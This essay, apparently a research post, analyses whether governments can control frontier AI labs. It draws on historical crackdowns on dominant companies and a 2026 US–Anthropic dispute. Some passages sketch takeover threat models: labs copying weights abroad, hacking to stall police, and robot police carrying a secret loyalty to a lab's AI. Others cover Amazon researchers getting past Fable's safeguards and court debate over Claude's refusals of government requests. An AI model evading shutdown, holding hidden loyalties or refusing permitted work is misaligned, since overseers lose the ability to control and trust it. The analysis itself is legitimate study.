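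The government can put pressure on AI companies' cloud providers because it is one of their customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have military contracts. During the government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Thompson thought this ban would have devastated Anthropic, but that the law limited it to work on government contracts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* objected that allowing such bans would let the government destroy any domestic company it wanted.

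A lab can protect itself against losing one compute provider by renting from several. Forlini describes software that Anthropic built to distribute its work among different providers and types of chip. This would not help if a court gave all the providers the same order. Such an order would also hurt the providers, since Anthropic has promised them hundreds of billions of dollars and several have invested in it.

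### Networks, money and licenses

Cutting a data center's fiber-optic cables would immediately disconnect its customers, its remote staff and perhaps neighboring businesses on the same cables. It would also stop the lab from stealing data or attacking computers elsewhere. But the machines inside could keep training a model, so disconnection is better at containing an AI than at stopping research. The president can take control of American communications lines during a war or the threat of one, but at other times officials would probably need a court order. The lab could install satellite links, although these are slower and the government also has power over the companies that run them.

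Discouraging investors is one of the slower ways a state can put financial pressure on an AI company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October. Its spending on compute and infrastructure had reached close to $40 billion a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, the cash would cover these costs for over three years even if Anthropic earned nothing. An investor boycott would therefore slow Anthropic's expansion long before it forced the company to shut down any machines. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier labs' compute.

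A government could quickly put financial pressure on a lab by freezing its accounts. The lab couldn't pay its staff or landlords, and its suppliers and shareholders would suffer too. But the main American sanctions law is for threats that come largely from abroad, so the government would need a court's help to freeze the accounts of a purely domestic company. A lab could keep money in other countries, but it might struggle to spend it because so many international payments involve American banks and the dollar.

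Export law is faster than either. The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) considers this power the most likely basis for the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and calls the order's breadth unprecedented. The order covered every foreign national, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, and the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply.

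An order like this can affect hundreds of millions of users within hours, most of whom have nothing to do with the dispute. A lab could reduce the damage by checking its customers' nationality and continuing to serve Americans. But the order would not prevent American employees from using the model inside the company, so it is much less effective against a secret research project than against a product.

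### Staff and executives

Many of the people who build AI in the United States are immigrants. The research group MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 only 37% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States. Some have since become citizens or permanent residents, but the government could seriously slow a lab down by canceling the visas of those who haven't. This would uproot families and might send the researchers to a foreign competitor. The lab could open an office abroad for them or give more of their work to AI, so canceling visas becomes less effective as automated research improves.

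Security clearances give the government less leverage because most AI research doesn't require one. The government can suspend a clearance immediately, which stops an employee from working with classified information. The lab would lose classified contracts, but the agencies that rely on those contracts would also lose the lab's help.

Arresting executives or ordering them to stop can work quickly and harm very few bystanders. Prosecutors need evidence of a crime to arrest someone, but a judge can order a company to stop without a criminal charge, and can jail a manager who disobeys until they comply. These measures should be especially effective where a few people control the company, as Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to do indefinitely through a special class of shares. Executives could move abroad before a confrontation, but most of their employees would still be within reach,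 and few engineers would risk prison to keep a training run going.

An arrest stops the machines only if the people who run them obey. If a lab's AI agents could continue the research by themselves and nobody had told them to stop, the police would also have to go to the data centers.

Methods that spare bystanders tend to be slow, apart from orders against executives. Withholding chips hurts almost nobody outside the company, but it takes months. Occupying data centers takes hours, but it cuts off every customer. A government that notices a threat early can therefore choose a mild response, while one that notices late has to choose between harming many people and letting the company continue.

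### What happens to the weights

A state can seize a lab's chips, but it may not get every copy of the lab's model. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte, is a one-terabyte file, which takes about 13 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the lab expected a raid, it could have copies in several countries before the police arrived.

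A copy of the model is of limited use without chips. A single server with eight recent chips could hold the model and run several conversations at once, using about 20 kilowatts with cooling. A fleeing company might find a hundred such servers in a friendly country, which would together use two megawatts, or 1/2,500 of Anthropic's capacity in 2026. The company could keep using its AI for legal advice or hacking, but it would have far too little compute to run a large automated research program or serve many customers.

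Aschenbrenner feared that China would steal the weights of an automated researcher and start its own rapid cycle of AI improvement. China could run such a cycle because it also has chips, factories and a huge electricity supply. A company fleeing its government has none of these unless a foreign state provides them.

### Moving abroad

Anthropic already has some computing capacity outside the United States. In a Forkast article, Lena Park counts capacity on three continents and argues that this geographic spread protects the company from shortages that hold back its rivals. The spread may also protect Anthropic a little from the US government, which can't send police to a data center in Norway.

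Other countries would welcome more data centers. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rank the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most attractive places to build one, mostly because projects there start running soonest. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime and drop the United States to fifth place. If the American government made building at home too slow or risky, labs would have good reason to build their next ones abroad.

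A company that moves abroad is still subject to state power. The new host would control the electricity and the police, and might demand more than the old one did. The US government could also pressure the host or refuse to license exports of American chips. And a move takes years, so the company would have to start long before its government saw it as a threat.

### What the state cannot take by force

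If the government shuts a lab down, it stops the company from using its AI but doesn't gain the ability to use the AI itself. To run the AI, the government would need the weights, the encryption keys, working data centers and enough willing engineers. It could put its own managers in charge, but they would depend on the engineers to explain the system, and the engineers could resign.

In the 2026 dispute, the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a security risk, and also to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry, to make the company remove its restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. A government may have good reasons to make both threats, but if it carries out the first, it loses some of what it wants from the second.

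### When the leverage would fail

A private army would be the most obvious way to defeat the police. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the effect of a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive.

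But the coalition had spent decades building its tanks and aircraft, and a lab with brilliant weapon designs would still have to build the weapons. The government would lose its leverage only if the lab could build enough of them before officials noticed, or too quickly for officials to stop it once they did.

Hacking requires no factory, so it could threaten the state's control earlier than manufactured weapons could. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down older militaries through hacking alone. A lab with such a system could disrupt police communications or take over a utility's control room. But workers could still cut power to the lab's data center by opening a circuit breaker by hand, and police could drive there without using a computer. To keep its machines running, the lab would have to cause enough confusion to stop the government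 from organizing either response.

Robot labor would remove the lab's dependence on people. Today technicians replace failed parts, guards open the gates and engineers supervise the training, and a court can order any of them to stop. If robots did these jobs, the state would have to use force against the site itself. Robots that could also build power plants and chip factories would eventually let a company replace the electricity and chips that a government had cut off, provided the company had land where it could build undisturbed.

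Robots could also weaken the state from within. Aschenbrenner worries that a dictator with perfectly obedient robot police and soldiers would no longer have to fear a coup. The same reasoning applies to whoever controls the robots' software. If a government replaced most of its police with robots that ran on one lab's AI, and the lab had given that AI a secret loyalty to the lab, an order to raid the lab might not be carried out. Officials could prevent this by keeping enough human officers or by buying robots from several suppliers.

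More efficient algorithms might weaken the state's leverage even if the lab had no weapons or robots. If a lab could develop dangerous AI on a few thousand chips, it could do so in an ordinary-looking warehouse that drew a few megawatts. The police would have to find the warehouse before they could shut it down.

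## How governments have subdued dominant companies

A state can cut off a lab's chips, electricity and staff, but officials may not use that power successfully. The best evidence comes from past contests between governments and companies that dominated an industry. Governments have won many of these contests, a few within days, but the most famous American victories took years.

### Standard Oil

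By 1879 John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining. It hid many of its holdings in partnerships and private agreements. In 1892 an Ohio court ordered it to dissolve the trust that held its companies together. According to the ABA Journal's *May 15, 1911*, Standard pretended to comply by selling 64 of the companies to 20 others that it still controlled. It then reorganized in New Jersey, where the law let one corporation own others. Standard had outmaneuvered Ohio, since the court probably would not have accepted the sale if it had understood it.

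The federal government sued Standard Oil on November 15, 1906. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Standard Oil Co. of N. J* lists 70 affiliated companies and nine individuals as defendants. The trial court ordered Standard's dissolution in November 1909, and the Supreme Court upheld the order on May 15, 1911, four and a half years after the government sued and 19 years after the Ohio order. UPI's *Supreme Court decision breaking up Standard Oil* (1911) reported the next day that the company had six months to break itself up.

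Standard's owners lost very little. They received shares in all the successor companies, which the economist Robert Crandall counts as 38. In *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2001), he calculates that Standard's share price fell 10.9% relative to the market in the month the government sued. But investors who held their shares from then until the breakup did much better than the market.

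Competition had also weakened Standard before the courts did. Between 1899 and 1911 its share of refining capacity fell from 82% to 64%, largely because rivals grew around new oil fields in Texas, Oklahoma and California. Crandall finds no sign that the breakup lowered oil prices. He was a consultant to Microsoft when it was fighting its own breakup, so his conclusion calls for some caution. But the dates and market shares alone suggest that the government acted after Standard's power had peaked.

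### AT&T and IBM

AT&T ran nearly the whole American telephone system, and the government needed three attempts to break it up. The government first sued in July 1913, and AT&T settled that year by agreeing to give up its controlling stake in the telegraph company Western Union and connect some independent phone companies to its long-distance lines. The government sued again in 1949, and a 1956 settlement left the phone system intact but kept AT&T out of the computer business.

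The government filed its third suit against AT&T on November 20, 1974. AT&T came to expect to lose and offered to give up its local phone companies. The two sides settled on January 8, 1982, and the split took effect on January 1, 1984, a little over nine years after the suit began. AT&T's book value fell by about 70%. It kept its long-distance business, its equipment maker and half of its research laboratories, and it won the right to sell computers. SBC, one of the new regional companies, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

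On the day it settled with AT&T, the Justice Department also dropped the case it had filed against IBM 13 years earlier. IBM kept its whole business and hadn't needed to deceive anyone. *Failed Expectations* (Kovacic, 1989) reports that the trial lasted 700 days and produced a transcript of more than 104,000 pages. The government spent almost $17 million on the case, not counting expert witnesses, and IBM surely spent several times as much. By 1982, according to Crandall, IBM no longer sold any product it had offered in 1969, so a remedy designed for the original complaint would have made little sense.

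### Microsoft and Google

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft on May 18, 1998, accusing it of illegally protecting its Windows monopoly from competitors such as the Netscape browser. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson, who compared Microsoft to the Standard Oil trust, held it liable on April 3, 2000, according to *Antitrust Divestiture in Network Industries*. Two months later he ordered the company to split in two.

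An appeals court agreed in June 2001 that Microsoft had broken the law, but it threw out the order to break up the company. The Justice Department, by then under a new president, stopped seeking a breakup and settled the case on November 2, 2001. Microsoft stayed whole but had to share technical information with other software makers and let computer manufacturers promote rival programs.

The government's case against Google's search business has already taken almost twice as long. The Justice Department sued on October 20, 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025 Mehta refused the department's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive contracts and made Google share some data with competitors. ChatGPT had come out two years into the lawsuit, and Mehta gave competition from AI as one reason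 for restraint.

Both sides have appealed, so six years after the government sued, it is still unsettled what Google will have to do. Federal and state enforcers object that Google is still allowed to share advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). The states argue that this leaves Google "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the court to overturn the whole verdict (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

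A second judge, Leonie Brinkema, found that Google had also monopolized advertising technology. She too declined to break the company up, in an order that became public on September 16, 2026. Vaheesan (2026) complains in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that both judges found serious violations and then left Google with the means to repeat them. His institute filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. Federal enforcers have now failed in all three recent attempts to break up a major technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

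### Yukos

Yukos produced about a fifth of Russia's oil. Its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was the richest person in the country and funded opposition parties. Russian authorities arrested his business partner Platon Lebedev on July 2, 2003, and Khodorkovsky on October 25. The state then claimed that Yukos owed an enormous amount in unpaid taxes.

To collect the money, officials auctioned most of the company's largest oil-producing subsidiary on December 19, 2004. The winner was a firm set up 13 days earlier with about $358 in capital. It bid $9.3 billion, less than half of what bankers thought the stake was worth. The state oil company Rosneft soon owned the firm. Yukos went bankrupt and ceased to exist in November 2007. Khodorkovsky stayed in prison until December 2013.

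Yukos lost everything despite its money and lawyers. In 2014 arbitrators in The Hague ordered Russia to pay the former majority shareholders more than $50 billion. The award came too late to save the company, and Russia has fought it ever since.

The state gained control of the oil almost a year and a half after the arrests, and it needed the cooperation of judges and tax officials to do so.

### Ant Group and Alibaba

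China's government acted even faster against Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba. Ma also controlled Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay. In October 2020 Ant was about to sell shares worth about $34 billion, which would have been the largest stock market listing up to then. On October 24 Ma gave a speech criticizing China's financial regulators. They summoned him on November 2, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to start.

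On December 24, 2020, the market regulator announced an antitrust investigation of Alibaba. It fined the company 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) on April 10, 2021. Two days later, regulators told Ant to reorganize as a financial holding company, which put it under much closer supervision by the central bank. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023.

Alibaba remained a single company and is now one of China's leading AI developers, with its Qwen models. The fine equaled about 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, so it could easily pay. The government apparently wanted to make the company obey without ruining it.

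### The steel seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike over pay. President Harry Truman feared a shortage of weapons, so on April 8 he ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept their jobs but now worked for the government.

The companies obeyed the order and sued. Fifty-five days after the order, on June 2, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no authority to seize the mills. The companies got them back, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

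This was a defeat for a president, but not for the whole U.S. government. No law authorized the seizure, and Congress had decided against giving presidents this power when it wrote a labor law in 1947. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the president defies Congress. If Congress had passed a law allowing Truman to seize the mills, the companies might well have lost.

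### The East India Company

The East India Company came closer to being a state than almost any other company. Queen Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. After its victory at Plassey in 1757, it came to rule Bengal, and by the early 1800s it had about 200,000 soldiers. A letter from Bengal took around six months to reach London, so the company's officers could conquer a province before anyone in Britain could object.

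Parliament got its chance to control the East India Company when the company ran short of money and asked for a loan. The Regulating Act of 1773 limited its dividends and made its directors show ministers their correspondence from India about government and war. Ten years later, the company was still powerful enough to help defeat a bill that would have taken control of it, and King George III dismissed the ministers behind the bill. But in 1784 a new government set up a board to supervise the company's political decisions.

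The East India Company needed Parliament to renew its charter about every twenty years, and Parliament demanded more each time. In 1813 Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India, and in 1833 it made the company stop trading altogether. Many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the next year the Crown took over its territory and army. Shareholders continued to receive a guaranteed dividend of 10.5% until the company dissolved in 1874.

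The East India Company's army could conquer Bengal, but it could not protect the company from Parliament. The directors, the shareholders and the families of many officers lived in Britain, and the company relied on the Royal Navy to protect its ships. This partly supports the view that a company with formidable weapons may still depend on its home government. However, Parliament needed 85 years to take full control, and Britain kept the territory that the company had conquered without the government's permission.

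### How long the contests took

The table lists the contests from shortest to longest. Each duration starts with the government's first formal move. The last column shows how many times the length of task that AI can complete would double in that time, using METR's recent estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months.

| Company | Main tool | From first move to result | What the company kept | AI doublings in that time |
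|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group | Suspended listing | 1 day (2020) | Its business, under closer supervision | 0.01 |
| Steel companies | Seizure | 55 days until the court reversed it (1952) | Everything | 0.5 |
| Alibaba | Antitrust investigation | 3.5 months (2020–21) | Everything except the fine | 1 |
| Yukos | Arrests, tax claims | 17.5 months until it lost its main subsidiary (2003–04) | Nothing by 2007 | 5 |
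| Microsoft | Lawsuit | 3.5 years (1998–2001) | The whole company | 12 |
| Standard Oil | Lawsuit | 4.5 years (1906–11) | Its owners kept shares in every part | 15 |
| Google (search) | Lawsuit | Over 6 years so far (from 2020) | The whole company so far | 20 so far |
| AT&T | Lawsuit | 9 years (1974–84) | Long-distance service, manufacturing, half of its laboratories | 30 |
| IBM | Lawsuit | 13 years (1969–82) | Everything | 43 |
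| East India Company | Laws, charter renewals | 85 years (1773–1858) | A guaranteed dividend | 283 |

Fifteen doublings would multiply the length of AI's tasks by about 33,000. If today's best public models can do 27-hour tasks, then by the end of a lawsuit as long as Standard Oil's, models could do tasks that take a person more than 400 years of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last even two more years, so this is not a sensible forecast. But a court that took four years to judge a lab would almost certainly be judging models that the lab had long since replaced, as IBM had replaced its computers.

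The comparison does not show that a lab would become 33,000 times as powerful relative to its government. The ability to complete longer tasks does not translate directly into political or military power, and rival labs would also improve, as would any AI that officials used.

It also overstates how long a company can act freely. A judge can order a company to stop a practice while the lawsuit is still going on, and companies may become more careful as soon as the government sues. Kovacic cites Don Waldman's finding that the threat of a breakup led some dominant firms to behave in ways that made it easier for competitors to enter their markets. And a government that feared for its own survival would not start with an antitrust suit. Most of these lawsuits concerned competition, where a few years' delay costs consumers money but doesn't endanger the state.

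### Why some tools work in days

The fast tools took effect before the dispute was settled. Ant could not list its shares without permission, so it had to wait. Khodorkovsky was in jail during his trial. Truman seized the steel mills and defended the action in court afterwards. In an ordinary lawsuit, the company keeps operating until a judge rules, so delay favors it.

A government can restrain a company especially easily when the company needs a license, because officials only have to withhold it. American labs generally don't need a license to train a model or use it internally, so the United States has no equivalent of the power that China used against Ant.

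Courts that can overrule officials make the fast tools less reliable. Russian judges did not stop the dismantling of Yukos, and Ant had little prospect of getting a Chinese court to restore its listing, but the American steel companies won in court in less than two months. Judicial independence is valuable even though it might let a dangerous lab keep running, because it would also protect a harmless one from a vengeful president. The American government can still act quickly where Congress has already delegated the power, as it did in June 2026, when an export order disabled two of Anthropic's models within hours.

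### The companies that left no case

Famous crackdowns are a biased sample because people remember the cases that governments brought and won. Kovacic counts 145 federal monopolization cases between 1890 and the late 1980s, and the government obtained a substantial breakup in only 34, or 23%. The campaign from 1969 to 1982 was the most ambitious and had especially disappointing results. One case, against Exxon and other oil companies, never reached trial despite eight years of preparation.

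Of the 423 cases in Crandall's figures, all of which the government won or settled, just 63 led to the sale of part of a business or the dissolution of an organization. Most of these involved companies that had merged or conspired with one another, so a court could separate them fairly easily. Only three involved a single company that had done neither. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown mainly by hiring people and renting computers rather than by merging, so a judge would probably find them harder to divide.

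Even these counts leave out companies that no government ever challenged. Suppose 40 powerful companies did something that officials would try to stop if they knew about it and dared to act. If officials challenged 20 of them and subdued 16, historians would find a success rate of 80%. The true rate would be 16 out of 40, or 40%.

The bias can also make governments look weaker than they are. Some companies abandon a plan as soon as an official objects, and those conflicts don't become famous cases either. If 30 more companies had done so, the government would have prevailed in 46 of 70 conflicts, or 66%. Nobody has counted either group, so we can't reliably estimate from history how often states win. The historical cases do show that states with very different laws have subdued enormous companies, and that a large company can outlast a government that chooses a slow method.

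Companies that successfully deceive a government are particularly likely to be missing from the known cases, because the records would show them as law-abiding businesses. Ohio's experience with Standard Oil is known only because later investigators uncovered it.

### How an AI company differs

In most of these cases, officials already knew what the company controlled. Americans used AT&T's telephones every day, and Yukos could not hide its oil fields. The cases are therefore much better evidence that a state can coerce a company than that it will notice a danger in time. An AI lab's most important asset could be an internal model whose abilities officials don't know about.

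Legal delays may also help an AI company more than they helped the older monopolies. While the government was preparing its cases, new oil fields weakened Standard Oil and personal computers weakened IBM, so the slow pace of the lawsuits did less harm. If automated research widened an AI lab's lead, the lab would instead grow stronger with each year in court. If its rivals kept pace, the older cases would be a better guide.

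A government also has more to lose from attacking a company that its military needs. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop the AT&T case because he thought a breakup would damage a network the armed forces relied on. The department went ahead anyway. The phones kept working during the breakup, but a lab's models might stop working if the government arrested its engineers or seized its computers. Military need can also push a government to act against a company, as when Truman seized the steel mills, but then officials want to keep the company running.

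An AI lab could be easier to subdue than a steelmaker or a phone company because a government that has a model's weights can copy the model in minutes, which it can't do with a steel mill. A court could order a lab to give its best model to its rivals, which would end an exclusive lead without shutting anything down. American courts have ordered companies to license their patents in many monopoly cases, although Kovacic notes that most commentators think this did little to reduce concentration. Sharing a model might do more, unless the lab had trained a much better one before the court enforced the order.

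## The United States government against Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 the US government began removing Anthropic's AI from federal agencies, and in June it forced the company to take its two newest models offline. No other dispute has come as close to a real test of whether a state can control a frontier lab.

### The Pentagon's demand

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include a similar clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross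 Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that Congress had written surveillance law before AI made so much more surveillance possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth told the company on February 24 that its concerns were "understandable", but that no supplier would hold a veto over the military. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, had a more specific complaint. He said Anthropic's leaders had stated in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. It is easy to see why a military would reject that. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) also objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Thayer works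 at a think tank sympathetic to the administration and filed a brief supporting the government.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms, and Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk" and forbidding military contractors to do business with it.

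Several agencies obeyed the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the whole department 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products.

The two sides were still negotiating. On March 2 Michael wrote a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On March 4 he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

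### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and companies have to challenge them in different courts. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Supply chain risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
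| Early ruling | The judge blocked the designation on March 26 | The judges left the designation in force on April 8 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the government, 2–1, September 25 |

The San Francisco case also covered Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors. Judge Rita Lin suspended both on March 26. That was 27 days after the announcements, half as long as the steel companies had to wait in 1952. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as long as it did so lawfully.

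The judges in Washington accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while its case went on, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they thought it would be worse for a court to manage how the military obtains AI during a war. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Claude under the 2018 law.

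In August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole justification was Michael's four-page memo, in which he cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

Michael had also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government's lawyers still argued that Anthropic might secretly change a model's behavior before delivering it. This concern resembles the worry about secret loyalties. It has some basis, because tests can miss behavior that appears only in rare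 circumstances, but it applies to every lab. Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why the Pentagon's own testing would be inadequate.

The Washington court reached the opposite conclusion a month later. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company can be a supply chain risk under the 2018 law even if it means no harm. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that they took "manipulate" to mean skillfully controlling something, for whatever reason. Under that reading, a supplier that openly restricts what its product will do can qualify. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress wrote the law to stop deliberate and deceptive subversion. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, fears that the government could now use the law to pressure contractors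 over ordinary license terms.

The majority also relied on Claude's record of refusals. Anthropic's restrictions on the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Katsas worried that an overly restricted model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Lin had given such refusals less weight. The one the government kept citing to her involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

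Both sides could win because the two laws differ, but the judges also disagreed about what had happened. Lin saw the government as punishing a critic, while Katsas and Rao saw it as a customer rejecting a seller's terms. As a result, the military can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the administration can't enforce Trump's ban across the government or stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on other business. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

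### How the June shutdown happened

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards against hacking. Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected organizations, for defending software against attack. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

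On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that people could get around Fable's safeguards (Digital Today, citing Politico). Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors and suppliers, had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed export controls when he refused (Fortune, 2026). A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. According to Politico, officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the models within 24 hours.

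Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the order arrived early that evening and that users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had refused a request, but it obeyed the legal order in less than five hours, though it publicly called the order a mistake.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. Lutnick relied partly on a power over emerging technologies in a 2018 export control law. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

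### Was the order legal?

It's unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything, because people abroad who use Fable receive its answers but not the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat such access as a release of the technology. The department could reply that foreign developers can train their own models on Fable's answers, as Anthropic itself has complained.

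Congress also seems to have doubted whether existing law covers remote use. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that in January the House passed a bill that would extend export controls to such use. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks the government had a factual basis for its fears about foreign military intelligence but, like Just Security, finds no precedent for an order covering every foreigner.

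One of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23. Anthropic itself negotiated, and its technical staff met officials almost every day.

### Was the danger real?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same flaws as Fable. Anthropic tested eight models on the single exploit, and all of them could reproduce it, including a Chinese model and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. The company had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. They wrote that the order had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems, according to Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026).

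Sacks considered the bypass far more serious and compared its effect to making a cyberweapon work. Officials also had Anthropic's own warnings as evidence, since the company had called an earlier version of Mythos too dangerous to release widely. A security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) said that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a munition.

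### How it ended

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back the next day. Users had been without it for 18 days, though they could still use Anthropic's other models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses that had built Fable into their own software to find and redirect every connection to it.

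Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks more harmless requests. The company promised to give officials earlier access to major new models, warn them quickly about serious bypasses, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Early access would make it harder for Anthropic to conceal what its products can do. But the promise concerns tests before a broad release, so it may not cover a model the company uses only internally.

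### The threat to other labs

The government's actions against Anthropic may have influenced OpenAI, which had just seen what could happen to a company that said no to the government. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved customers after a government request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to be cautious.

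Michael made the threat explicit in October, when he was also a member of Trump's task force on superintelligence. In an interview for The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, he promised to use export controls and other executive powers against labs that would not cooperate with the government. The June order makes the threat credible despite the legal doubts. If labs give in whenever officials threaten export controls, judges may never rule on whether the controls are lawful.

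### How much power the government had

The June shutdown is strong evidence that the American government can act fast. It learned of the problem two days after Fable's release and decided what to do in about a day, and Anthropic complied that night. The shutdown therefore came about three days after the release, whereas antitrust cases take years.

The government found out so quickly because Fable was a public product. Amazon's researchers could test it, and Amazon's chief executive could call the White House. Nobody outside Anthropic could have tested a model that the company kept internal.

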